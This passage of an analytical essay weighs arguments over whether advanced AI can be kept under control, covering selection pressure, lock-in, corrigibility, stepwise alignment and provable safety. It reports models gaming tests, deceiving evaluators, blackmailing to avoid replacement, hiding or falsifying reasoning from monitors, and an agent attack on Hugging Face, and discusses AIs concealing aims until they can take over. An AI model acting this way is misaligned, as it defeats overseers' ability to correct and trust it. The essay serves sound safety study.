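That is a fair worry about any fixed list of things to monitor. But the Boeing flight landed safely, and the regulator then grounded similar aircraft for inspection. A process that takes centuries should give plenty of warnings like this. Manufacturers started selling chlorofluorocarbons in the 1930s, chemists worked out in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them. Petillo's answer to such examples is that people look after their environment because they depend on it, and the machinery wouldn't depend on our environment. This is a good reason to expect indifferent machinery to let us die, but a weaker reason to expect the same of machinery that starts out caring whether we live, which is the case the argument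 has to cover.

Another reader asked why an aligned AI that came to accept the argument wouldn't shut itself down. Ellen replied that selection might already have removed its ability to do so. Petillo thought it would depend on timing. An AI still inside a laboratory could persuade its operators never to build another. One that already ran much of the world might make things worse by shutting down, because the parts hardest to shut down would remain.

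### Perpetual control

Yampolskiy compares safe superintelligence to perpetual motion, and the comparison applies naturally to machinery of this kind. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out the premises behind his version. One that fits Landry and Ellen's picture particularly well is that a self-modifying system can store parts of its code in the environment, so someone could inspect the whole machine and still miss some of what determines its behavior.

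Ellen's own version of the analogy compares a "perpetual learning machine" to a perpetual motion machine. The motion machine loses energy to its surroundings and stops. The learning machine would keep running, but each encounter with the world would change it slightly, and it would gradually lose its potential to work *as intended*. To keep it safe, engineers would have to build in perpetual control. He says the resemblance grows as one considers longer periods of time.

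The analogy with perpetual motion fails because a control system can use outside energy. A perpetual motion machine is impossible because it may not use any, but a control system can draw on as much sunlight as it needs to repair its own errors. Living things have done this for billions of years, and some of their genes have hardly changed in that time.

Ellen could answer that natural selection preserved those genes because organisms with broken copies died. Nothing similar would preserve a machine's concern for people, unless somebody arranged for the machinery to stop working without it. So a changing population can preserve some of its features almost indefinitely, as living things have, but the features we care about may not be among them.

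### Mitchell Porter's objections

The best criticism of *The Control Problem* came from Mitchell Porter, in the comments below it. Porter agreed that pressure from substrate needs is real and liked the attempt to think about AI as an ecologist would. But he thought Ellen weakened the case by presenting it as a logical impossibility, when it was really "a scenario that is plausible given the way the world works". He said it would be easy to describe toy worlds in which a mind does manage its own evolution, and whether that is true of our world depends on the facts.

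Porter also gave examples of lasting restraint. Parents can toilet-train a child, so perhaps engineers could give an AI an instinct against pollution. Most Hindus in India have refused to eat cows for many generations, although the meat would feed them, so perhaps a civilisation of machines could have a culture that protected the Earth. He also suggested that the machines might not need the Earth at all, because they would have the rest of the solar system.

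Ellen replied that infants depend on adults, and that evolution has favoured children who listen to them. Cows need nearly the same environment as people do, and people gain from keeping them alive. Self-sufficient machinery would need a different environment from people and would not gain from keeping them alive. As for the solar system, he compared expecting the machines to leave together to expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. Some would stay, because staying takes fewer resources. He also said that Hinduism, at about 4,000 years old, is very young on an evolutionary timescale, and that restraint among the machines would have to be nearly universal.

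The points about infants and cows are good, but the rest of the reply is weaker. Four thousand years is eight times as long as Landry estimates we have, although machine generations might be far shorter than human ones. Restraint also doesn't have to be universal to work. Societies limit theft without making everybody honest, because the honest majority can catch thieves. A few defecting machines would be fatal only if the others couldn't notice and stop them, which is the point in dispute.

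Porter then raised redundancy, the old engineering method of installing so many independent safeguards that disaster happens only if they all fail at once. He thought a superintelligence might keep itself stable this way even over geological time. Ellen answered that redundancy works in aircraft because the software stays the same and engineers know what they are protecting, whereas AGI would keep changing in ways its original safeguards weren't designed for. This is probably Ellen's strongest reply, and it does rule out relying on safeguards that never change. But safeguards can change too, and he doesn't show that they must fall behind the system.

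All these replies rest on what Ellen calls a "fundamental inequality". Control works through a limited number of sensors and actuators, while selection can act through every physical effect that a part has on its surroundings. He is right that selection has vastly more effects to act through, but a controller only has to stop the lethal ones from building up. A lock can keep out burglars without tracking their movements. For a proof, Landry and Ellen would need to show that control can't stop the lethal effects in particular from building up.

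In late 2023 Ellen used *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability* to advertise for collaborators, and acknowledged there that nobody had yet written the theorem in mathematical notation. Landry had formalised his reasoning, but in his own analytical language, so other researchers couldn't readily check it. He needed about eight hours of conversation to convey a model of it to Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had agreed to advise the project.

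Sandberg suggested studying a toy version of the problem in which the AGI and the system meant to align it are both functions on strings of bits. The functions vary in complexity and in "hashiness", meaning how thoroughly they mix up their input. Changing one bit of the input to a very hashy function changes the output in a seemingly random way. Researchers could then study how complex and hashy the AGI can become before no alignment system can keep it producing the desired output.

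This is a sensible approach, because it could turn "too complex to control" into a definite threshold. But any theorem would apply only to AI that scrambles information that much, and engineers usually try to build systems in which small changes have small effects. The reading list for the *Limits to Control Workshop*, held in Louisville in June 2025, included a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron. The paper seems not to have been published, so the inequality remains a conjecture.

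### What exact copying can preserve

The main opposing case is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed goals without losing any information, and to build institutions that competently pursue those goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

Their starting point is that computers can copy digital information almost perfectly. Suppose each stored copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. A system that keeps three copies and uses the majority value gets the bit wrong only if at least two flip, which has a probability of about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. With seven copies, at least four must flip, and the probability falls to about 3.5 × 10⁻²³. A system that stored a trillion bits with seven copies each, and repaired them once a year for a million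 years, would have about a 1-in-30,000 chance of getting any bit wrong.

The arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently. A meteor that hit a data centre would destroy every copy inside it, so the institution would also have to spread the copies around the world.

A commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed*, an excerpt from the argument that Ellen posted in December 2023, suggested that a large population of identical AIs could keep checking one another's entire software and switch off any copy that had changed. Ellen answered that this works for bits because an error in a bit is easy to define, but errors are harder to define in a neural network, and harder still in an automated production chain. Landry and Ellen argue that a system can copy its code exactly but not the code's effects, which depend on where the code runs. For example, a pump-control program that is harmless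 beside a large river might drain a small one.

Finnveden and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They write that error correction doesn't protect against unpredictable changes that come from processing data correctly. An AI has to keep learning if it is to be any use, and what it learns may shift its goals, unless its designers can keep the goals separate from the rest of its thinking. (Whether an AI could prove that its goals will survive a rewrite is a further problem, this time in logic.)

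So they add several institutional safeguards. For hard questions, the institution could start fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and let them discuss the answer. It could frequently reset its working AIs to a thoroughly tested state. Where a job needed long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the experienced AI and block any catastrophic action. An institution extremely concerned about drift could halt technological progress altogether, or even forbid philosophy.

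These measures do more to answer Landry and Ellen than error correction does, because a reset removes a harmful change even if nobody has detected it. But they mainly preserve goals. An institution with perfectly stable goals could still poison a river by accident, although those goals would give it a reason to stop.

Finnveden and colleagues also assume that their institution already dominates the world, so it can take slow and expensive precautions. They expect that, given enough time, people could align AI of roughly human ability, and they admit they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could choose to stagnate. If they are right, Landry and Ellen are wrong to say that AGI would *necessarily* cause our extinction. But that wouldn't mean that companies racing one another would take such precautions,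 and the same methods could preserve a dictator's goals just as well as kind ones.

### Growth against detection

A toy calculation with invented numbers makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose that a harmful variant makes 1 + *s* copies of itself for each copy that an ordinary variant makes, and that checks remove a fraction *d* of the harmful copies in every generation. The variant spreads if

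(1 + *s*)(1 − *d*) > 1.

If the growth advantage *s* is 0.05 and the checks catch 4% of the harmful copies, the left side is 1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008, and the variant spreads. It would grow from one part in a million to half the population in about 1,700 generations, or roughly 145 years at one generation a month. If the checks catch 5%, the left side is 0.9975 and the variant dies out.

This result counts against the claim that control must be comprehensive. The checks in the second case miss 95% of the harmful copies in each generation, but they still succeed because they run again every time the parts reproduce.

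But Ellen's point about undetected variants also applies in the model. Real variants would differ in how easy they were to catch, so the average detection rate could be very misleading. If the checks catch some rare variant only 1% of the time, it doubles about every 18 generations, however well they catch the others. The outcome therefore depends on *d* for the variant that is hardest to detect. New variants would also keep appearing. If one part in a million turned harmful in each generation, then even at a detection rate of 5% the harmful parts would level off at about 400 in a million rather than vanish. Those parts might do little damage or be disastrous, depending on what they do.

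If the system replaces a random tenth of its parts in every generation with copies of a tested original, the harmful variant shrinks even without detection, because its share is multiplied by about 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 each time. Landry and Ellen would probably reply that these resets discard useful learning along with the harmful changes, and that selection would favour any variant that avoided being reset. Both points seem true, so the system would have to protect its resets from its own parts, and somebody would have to accept the loss of useful learning.

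To settle whether control fails as parts are replaced, researchers would need to measure how often harmful variants arise, how much faster they multiply than other variants, how often the most elusive ones are detected, how faithfully parts pass on their differences, how long a generation lasts, and how much damage a variant does before something removes it. Nobody can measure these for self-sufficient machinery, because none exists. But researchers should be able to estimate some of them in small populations of software that copies and modifies itself. Those estimates would tell us more than further argument about whether control is fundamentally limited.

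Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, makes an argument from natural selection that doesn't depend on self-sufficient machinery. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that evolution needs only variation, some way of passing traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. He says AI development already has all three. Companies build on the systems that win customers and abandon the rest. If deceiving people or gaining influence over them helps a system compete, later systems will tend to do more of it.

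Hendrycks doesn't claim that control is impossible. He recommends designing the motives of AI systems carefully, constraining what they can do and creating institutions that reward cooperation. In his version, a harmful system's growth advantage comes largely from the market, so governments can change it. A fine large enough to make harmful systems unprofitable would turn *s* negative, so they would become less common even if inspectors caught only a few.

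## The case that control is possible, and the dispute over how to reach it

Hendrycks, like many AI safety researchers, takes the danger seriously but thinks people can do something about it. No known law of nature or theorem rules out a mind that is far more capable than ours and has the goals its builders chose.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI, supplies part of the argument in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He writes that intelligence can in principle serve any compact goal, a claim philosophers call orthogonality. He means this as a warning that a clever machine won't automatically be kind, but it also implies that a clever machine could in principle have kind goals.

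This is a reason to doubt that control is impossible, but it is far from a solution. Even if a suitable mind exists among all possible minds, people may be unable to find it, recognise it or keep it from changing as it learns.

People who accept that control is possible disagree bitterly about what to do next. Yudkowsky and his allies think humanity will fail on its present path and must stop. Others, including the leaders of some AI companies, think researchers can reach control step by step, using each system to help align the next.

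### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first attempt to fail

Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI that had a less than even chance of killing a billion people, as long as it performed a task big enough to stop others from building a lethal one. This is a much lower standard than that of Yampolskiy, who rejects anything short of certainty, but Yudkowsky still doesn't expect us to meet it.

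Yudkowsky thinks the missing ideas may be quite simple. He writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example comes from neural networks. For decades most of them used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that passes training signals poorly through many layers, until researchers found that a much simpler function, max(*x*, 0), works far better. He expects us to build superintelligence with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids because he thinks we won't have time to discover what works.

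His main reason is that we don't get a second attempt. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, divides the development of AI into Before and After. Before, an AI isn't able to kill everyone or to resist correction. After, it is, so it must never try. A long LessWrong discussion of the book, *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, reproduces a fuller version of the argument from the book's website. It goes roughly like this:

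1. Researchers can learn from serious failures only Before, since a serious failure After kills the researchers.
2. They therefore have to align an AI Before and rely on the alignment lasting.
3. An AI After is in a new situation, because it really could take over.
4. Researchers can simulate that situation, but whether the simulation is good enough depends on a theory of AI minds that nobody has tested After.
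5. So the first real test of alignment comes when failing it is fatal.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker the dictator of your country. You could first make him the mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. But if he behaved well, you still wouldn't know much about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople could beat him up.

The argument holds even if AI crosses the line gradually. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay defending it, points out that the German army entered France in 1940 one battalion at a time, but France still had no time to rebuild its fortifications in the right place.

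The same essay describes the Viking 1 lander, which NASA sent to Mars in 1975. Engineers couldn't repair it in person, so they designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update. Corrigibility would let people correct an AI as the radio link let engineers correct Viking, and it has the same weakness, because an error in the correcting mechanism can leave them with no way to correct anything. The radio link was still a good idea, since the lander had worked for six years by then.

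So far the argument shows only that the first attempt matters enormously. Whether it will probably fail depends on how alignment behaves when a system enters new conditions. *AGI Ruin* argues that abilities carry over to new conditions better than aims do. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but it may not correct wrong aims, because these can recommend the same action as the right aims in every test. Yudkowsky's example is human evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. Human intelligence carried over well enough to put people on the Moon, but people also invented contraception, which works against what evolution selected for.

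Evolution is only one case, as he admits, and unlike developers, it couldn't examine what it had produced and try again. However, developers train AI systems partly on human judgements of what the systems do, and a system can earn a good judgement by deceiving the judge. The developers' advantage over evolution therefore shrinks as their systems get better at deception.

Yudkowsky is also pessimistic about corrigibility. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being shut down, since "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He says researchers at MIRI looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts being shut down without trying to bring the shutdown about, and didn't find one. He compares training an AI to accept correction with training a system that has learned arithmetic to say that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might repeat this in training, but the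 exception would probably break once the system worked on harder mathematics.

He thinks building only weak, safe systems wouldn't help, because somebody else would build a strong one. He compares a weak system to a sponge, which is safe but can't stop a rival company from destroying the world six months later. In 2022 he thought restraint by the leading companies would only buy time unless progress in computer hardware and software halted worldwide. He and Soares call for such a halt in their book.

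Their conclusion follows from their premises. If the first attempt will probably fail, failure kills everyone and nobody can practise under real conditions, then we shouldn't make the attempt until we understand much more. Paul Christiano disputes that the first attempt will probably fail. A commenter under *Irretrievability* quotes his reply to *AGI Ruin*, in which he complains that Yudkowsky moves between claiming that we must get alignment right on the first critical try and claiming that we can't learn anything about alignment from experiments before it. Christiano expects us to learn a lot from them. The first claim is hard to deny and the second is too strong, so the dispute is about how much we can learn from earlier experiments.

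### A prohibition that could end

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that the work would be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it.

The early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement later gathered more than 71,000 signatures. In the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, according to Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

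Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban because he thinks no safe design exists. The statement leaves that question open, so people who think control is possible can sign it too. But its first condition is hard to meet, because scientists would have to agree that superintelligence will be safe before anyone had built one, relying on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. Anyone who accepts the one-attempt argument will doubt that such experiments are enough, and the statement gives no test for when a consensus exists.

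### The stepwise plan

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to try to work out how to align superintelligence within four years. The plan, described in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), was to build a trustworthy AI about as good at alignment research as people and then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

Leike has since moved to Anthropic, and he defends a version of the same plan in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He argues that today's researchers only have to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, rather than align superintelligence themselves. They can check the model's work because alignment research is their own field. Many copies of it could then work on aligning a more capable successor, which could help align the next one. Leike adds that if people can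 work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher can too.

That last point rests on a big assumption, that human researchers could solve the problem. If they couldn't, an automated researcher of the same ability would be stuck too. If they could, but only with fifty years of work, automated researchers would need to do that work before someone built superintelligence. This is possible, since machines can work fast and in parallel.

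The plan also has to work despite small mistakes, because no system in the chain will be perfectly aligned. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Christiano argues that a corrigible system helps to correct its own flaws. He uses "corrigible" broadly, for an AI that helps people notice mistakes, stay informed and remain in effective control.

Most agents would want their successors to share their own goals, so a distorted goal would persist from one generation to the next. But a corrigible agent would want its successor to share its *overseer's* preferences. If an AI slightly misunderstands what its overseer wants from a new power station, but knows that she would rather it understood her correctly, it has a reason to help her fix the error. Christiano concludes that there is a "broad basin of attraction" around corrigibility, meaning that systems that start out corrigible enough will become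 more so. He compares AI development to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble doesn't matter, while his opponents compare it to walking on a balance beam.

An AI that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values could turn against her as soon as their values diverged slightly. Christiano proposes instead to build agents that act on the overseer's short-term preferences, including her preference that the off switch work. He thinks this is fairly easy to learn, since a machine doesn't need a detailed model of human values to predict that people dislike being deceived. But he concedes that learned corrigibility can't by itself protect against a failure in the learning.

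Anthropic leaves open whether the plan will work. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) places the difficulty of building safe advanced AI anywhere from very easy to impossible, and sketches three scenarios.

| Scenario | What would be true | What Anthropic says it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps turn to AI's effects on society |
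| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and sound the alarm |

Anthropic adds that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until somebody builds very powerful AI. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument, and it comes from a company that is building AI systems. We might therefore see good behaviour from today's models in either scenario, which makes it weaker evidence than it seems.

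Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more confident. In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. The risks can never be zero, he writes, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

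Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this rather than arguing for it. That seems fair. Almost everyone agrees that careless developers are more dangerous than careful ones, but it doesn't follow that care is enough, since it could reduce accidents without making control possible.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also thinks the risk falls steeply with effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports his estimate that heavy investment in safety and political will for international coordination could cut the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. That is much lower than most pessimists' estimates, but few people would call it very small.

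### Whether success on weaker systems carries over

*A non-review* contains the best exchange on this question. In it, a critic of the book, who is an alignment researcher, argues that companies will release a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and with more responsibility, so there will be no single "Game Day". In the Bob example, there would be many Bobs. One would do an intern's job, a later one would manage a team, another might run a town, and people would watch all of them.

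The critic argues that disaster could arrive without warning only if models hid their aims perfectly for generation after generation while still making mistakes at everything else, which he finds very unlikely. He expects failures to grow in size, so if humanity loses, it will have had "many shots and missed them all".

His opponents accept that there will be many tests but reply that the last one still differs from the rest, because an AI that can't yet win has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. Its makers could remove every sign of scheming they can see without removing the scheming itself.

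One of the critic's allies remarks that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. New conditions often make no difference, so the newness of After doesn't by itself show that alignment will fail there. This is a good point, but unlike the machine, an intelligent system with bad aims would have a reason to behave differently exactly when its makers could no longer correct it.

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, offers a better comparison in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). A shipbuilder has to build an entirely new type of cargo ship and promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but can test it only on a lake. The first tests reveal leaks and poor balance, which the builder fixes quickly. Later tests find no more problems, although the ship may still be too weak for the sea. To find any remaining weaknesses,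 the builder has to calculate how waves, salt and age will affect each part.

Gillen thinks alignment research lacks the theory needed for calculations of that kind. In his comparison, the storm is the moment when an AI has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. He lists ways a mind could pass every earlier test and still behave differently at that point. For example, a person may have good habits that satisfy their parents, then drop them after examining them carefully. He concludes that the stepwise path is "near guaranteed to fail".

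He is far more confident here than his evidence justifies. He reached his estimate by imagining possible flaws and judging how likely each one is, and he admits that this method rewards creativity and may overstate the danger. But the ship comparison shows that you eventually learn nothing new from passing more tests of the same kind.

Leike partly agrees. He says researchers are still aligning models "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models produce. Once that stops being true, he writes, many current methods won't work in the same way. His plan is to hand the research to a trusted model before then, so he needs success to carry over only as far as a human-level researcher. That is a much shorter distance than the one to superintelligence. The model would still have to carry its own successors the rest of the way, though, and would face Gillen's problem when it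 did. (How a weaker overseer could judge those successors is a subject in its own right.)

### Whether errors shrink at each handover

Let *e*ₙ be the distance between what the *n*th system aims at and what people want. Suppose each system helps to build the next, multiplying the error it inherited by *k* and adding a fresh error *b*:

*e*ₙ₊₁ = *k* *e*ₙ + *b*.

If *k* is less than 1, errors shrink. With *k* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, the error settles at 2 however large it was at the start. With *k* = 1.5 and the same *b*, an error that starts at 2 grows to about 229 after ten handovers. Christiano's basin is in effect the claim that *k* is below 1 for any system that is corrigible enough. Yudkowsky expects *k* to rise above 1 at high levels of intelligence, if it was ever below 1.

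A basin also has an edge. Christiano's walkers stay in the ravine only if they never jump to a completely different part of the landscape, so one very bad handover could undo any number of good ones. (The chance of at least one such failure grows with the number of handovers.)

Gillen objects that tests can reveal only part of the error. Suppose a system starts with 90 units of visible error and 10 of hidden error, and each round of repairs halves the visible part. After five rounds, less than 3 units of visible error remain. The developers measure a 97% improvement, but the hidden error is still 10 units and now makes up more than three quarters of what is left. If the repairs teach the system to conceal its flaws, they also turn visible error into hidden error.

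Christiano would say that a corrigible system helps here, because it tries to inform its overseer about its flaws. Gillen replies that it can report only the flaws it knows about. Like its developers, an AI can only guess how it will behave after years of learning and redesign. This limits the basin's pull but doesn't eliminate it, because an honest guess from a well-informed system is still useful, particularly if the system guesses better than its developers do.

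Automated research creates another way for errors to go uncorrected. A reader of Leike's essay points out that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand copies checking each other's work might provide little more safety than one. The errors would also affect every small judgement about how to write code or what to plot, so nobody could inspect them all. Leike suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times, but this protects against careless mistakes much better than against mistakes the models share. Using models from several companies would help more, though companies train their models in similar ways and on much of the same text.

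It therefore isn't enough to ask whether *k* is above or below 1. Detectable errors will probably shrink at each handover, since fixing them is ordinary engineering and commercially useful. Undetected errors could easily persist or grow, and nobody has a good way to measure them.

### How the two forecasts have fared

Leike was nervous in early 2025, when several companies' new models cheated on tests, deceived people in evaluations or used blackmail in simulated scenarios to avoid being replaced. He now says his internal memo about this "didn't age well", because fairly simple changes to training produced much better behaviour within months. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a November 2025 essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, also calls most current models "pretty well aligned".

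This counts against anyone who expected alignment to fail at the first step. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had written that the field wasn't making real progress and wouldn't recognise progress if it occurred. But his central prediction concerns systems that could kill everyone, and no result from a weaker system can refute it. That makes the prediction unsatisfying as science, because nobody would survive a test that confirmed it, but it could still be true.

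One of his more specific arguments does relate to current evidence. He guessed that deliberate deception of programmers would appear neither unusually early nor unusually late among the alignment problems of superintelligence, so about half of them would appear after it. He also expected this deception to arise at the level of superintelligence. Researchers have already seen models deceive their testers, so they have had more time to study the problem than he expected. By his estimate, though, about half the problems have yet to appear.

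The stepwise camp has had mixed results too. OpenAI's four-year deadline expires in July 2027. In January 2026 Leike said that he was more optimistic than ever, and that an automated alignment researcher was in sight and would arrive through small improvements to existing models. He also said that aligning superintelligence was an unsolved problem, and reported little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, whose answers are difficult to score. In March, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) described models' alignment as improving with their capabilities, but not quickly enough to match the higher stakes.

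In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also alarmed him, and he said that less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He thought a more capable swarm with the same aims could have caused catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. The acceleration is consistent with Leike's warning in January that automated research might leave little time to align superintelligence, but it makes the gradual transition he hoped for less likely.

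The critic in *A non-review* predicted that visible failures would come before a fatal one. The attack fits that prediction, since it was a warning that hurt nobody. Whether warnings help depends on how people respond, and he acknowledged that people might explain them away.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November 2026), Mills reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources told her the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher told her that models smarter than us "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some insiders think researchers can fix these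 problems, while others want companies to stop training new models altogether.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work is still ahead, and that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

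Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so we can't infer from the story what share of staff agree. But the sources are close to the systems that the stepwise plan has to align next. If their account is right, the optimistic scenario, in which existing techniques are largely sufficient, is no longer credible. We still wouldn't know whether we are in the intermediate or the pessimistic scenario, and the insiders disagree about that.

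Six days after Mills's story, Amodei revealed a delay in training Anthropic's next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company postponed the first stage of training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

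It is far shorter than the pessimists think necessary. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answered in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he thinks the slowdown would probably require an international agreement. He wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. If those failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed.

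Amodei and Lifland both want AI development to slow down, and neither thinks control is impossible. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doesn't believe a year or two would be enough, even with AI speeding up the safety research. So much of their disagreement is about how long alignment will take, which neither can know with much confidence.

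Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI turned out to be impossible also depends on Anthropic finding out in time. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, and that it should therefore assume it may be in one until it has enough evidence that it isn't. A company that followed this rule strictly would need evidence that its next model was safe to build, and couldn't carry on just because nobody had proved the problem unsolvable.

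## The case for building only systems whose safety can be proved

Some researchers would make that requirement a rule for everyone. In their view, developers should choose designs that they can show to be safe and leave the rest unbuilt. (Requiring AI that always halts would be a choice of the same kind.)

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, sets out the fullest version of this view. It argues that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate safety, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do, and that tests alone aren't enough. ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

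Proponents of provable safety compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory has since cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, because bridge engineers mostly rely on calculations and generous margins, and don't prove that a bridge can't fall.

### The three parts of a guarantee

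A "guaranteed safe" system comes with a quantitative guarantee, which depends on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, the verifier either proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the chance that it fails to. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide.

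| Part | A weak version | The strongest version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | Human judges' intuitions about the system | A complete encoding of everything people want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

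Nobody has to use the strongest version of everything. A developer could model a machine's sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely.

One of the paper's examples is a household robot that has to move safely around people. Suppose its maker wants a guarantee that it will keep its distance. The obvious **specification**, "stay at least half a metre from everyone" (an invented figure), is impossible to meet, because a person can walk up to the robot. A better one is that the robot never moves while anyone is within half a metre.

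The **world model** might make four assumptions:

- People move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second.
- The robot moves at up to 1 metre per second.
- Its sensor detects everyone nearby and is accurate to 10 centimetres.
- The robot takes up to 0.2 seconds to react and another 0.5 seconds to stop.

This model allows every path a person could walk within the speed limit, rather than predicting which one they will take, and the proof has to cover all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people this way because it may be impossible to build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable.

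The **verifier** checks a proof that the robot will meet the specification if it brakes whenever its sensor reads less than 2.5 metres. In the 0.7 seconds it needs to stop, the robot travels at most 0.2 metres before braking and 0.25 metres while braking, and a person covers at most 1.4 metres, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 1.85 metres. Adding 0.1 metres for sensor error and the required half metre gives 2.45 metres, which is 5 centimetres less than the braking threshold.

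The proof doesn't depend on how the robot decides where to go. A neural network that nobody understands could plan its route, as long as the braking rule can always override the network.

But the guarantee doesn't cover cases where the world model is wrong. A child running at 4 metres per second would cover 2.8 metres in those 0.7 seconds and could collide with a robot that was still moving. A wet floor would lengthen the stopping distance, and the sensor might miss a baby under a blanket. The specification has gaps too, since a robot could meet it while knocking over a kettle or blocking a fire exit. The specification also forbids the robot from handing anyone a cup of tea. To allow that, the maker would have to permit slow movement at close range and prove a weaker guarantee.

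The paper accounts for errors in the model by including them in the guarantee. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, the system will meet its specification for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million per hour, a robot that runs all year has at most a 0.9% chance of breaking the specification. For a million robots, that could mean about 8,700 breaches a year. The formula is sound, but the maker has to estimate ε from tests and experience, the kind of evidence that the proof was meant to improve on.

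### Proofs from machines nobody trusts

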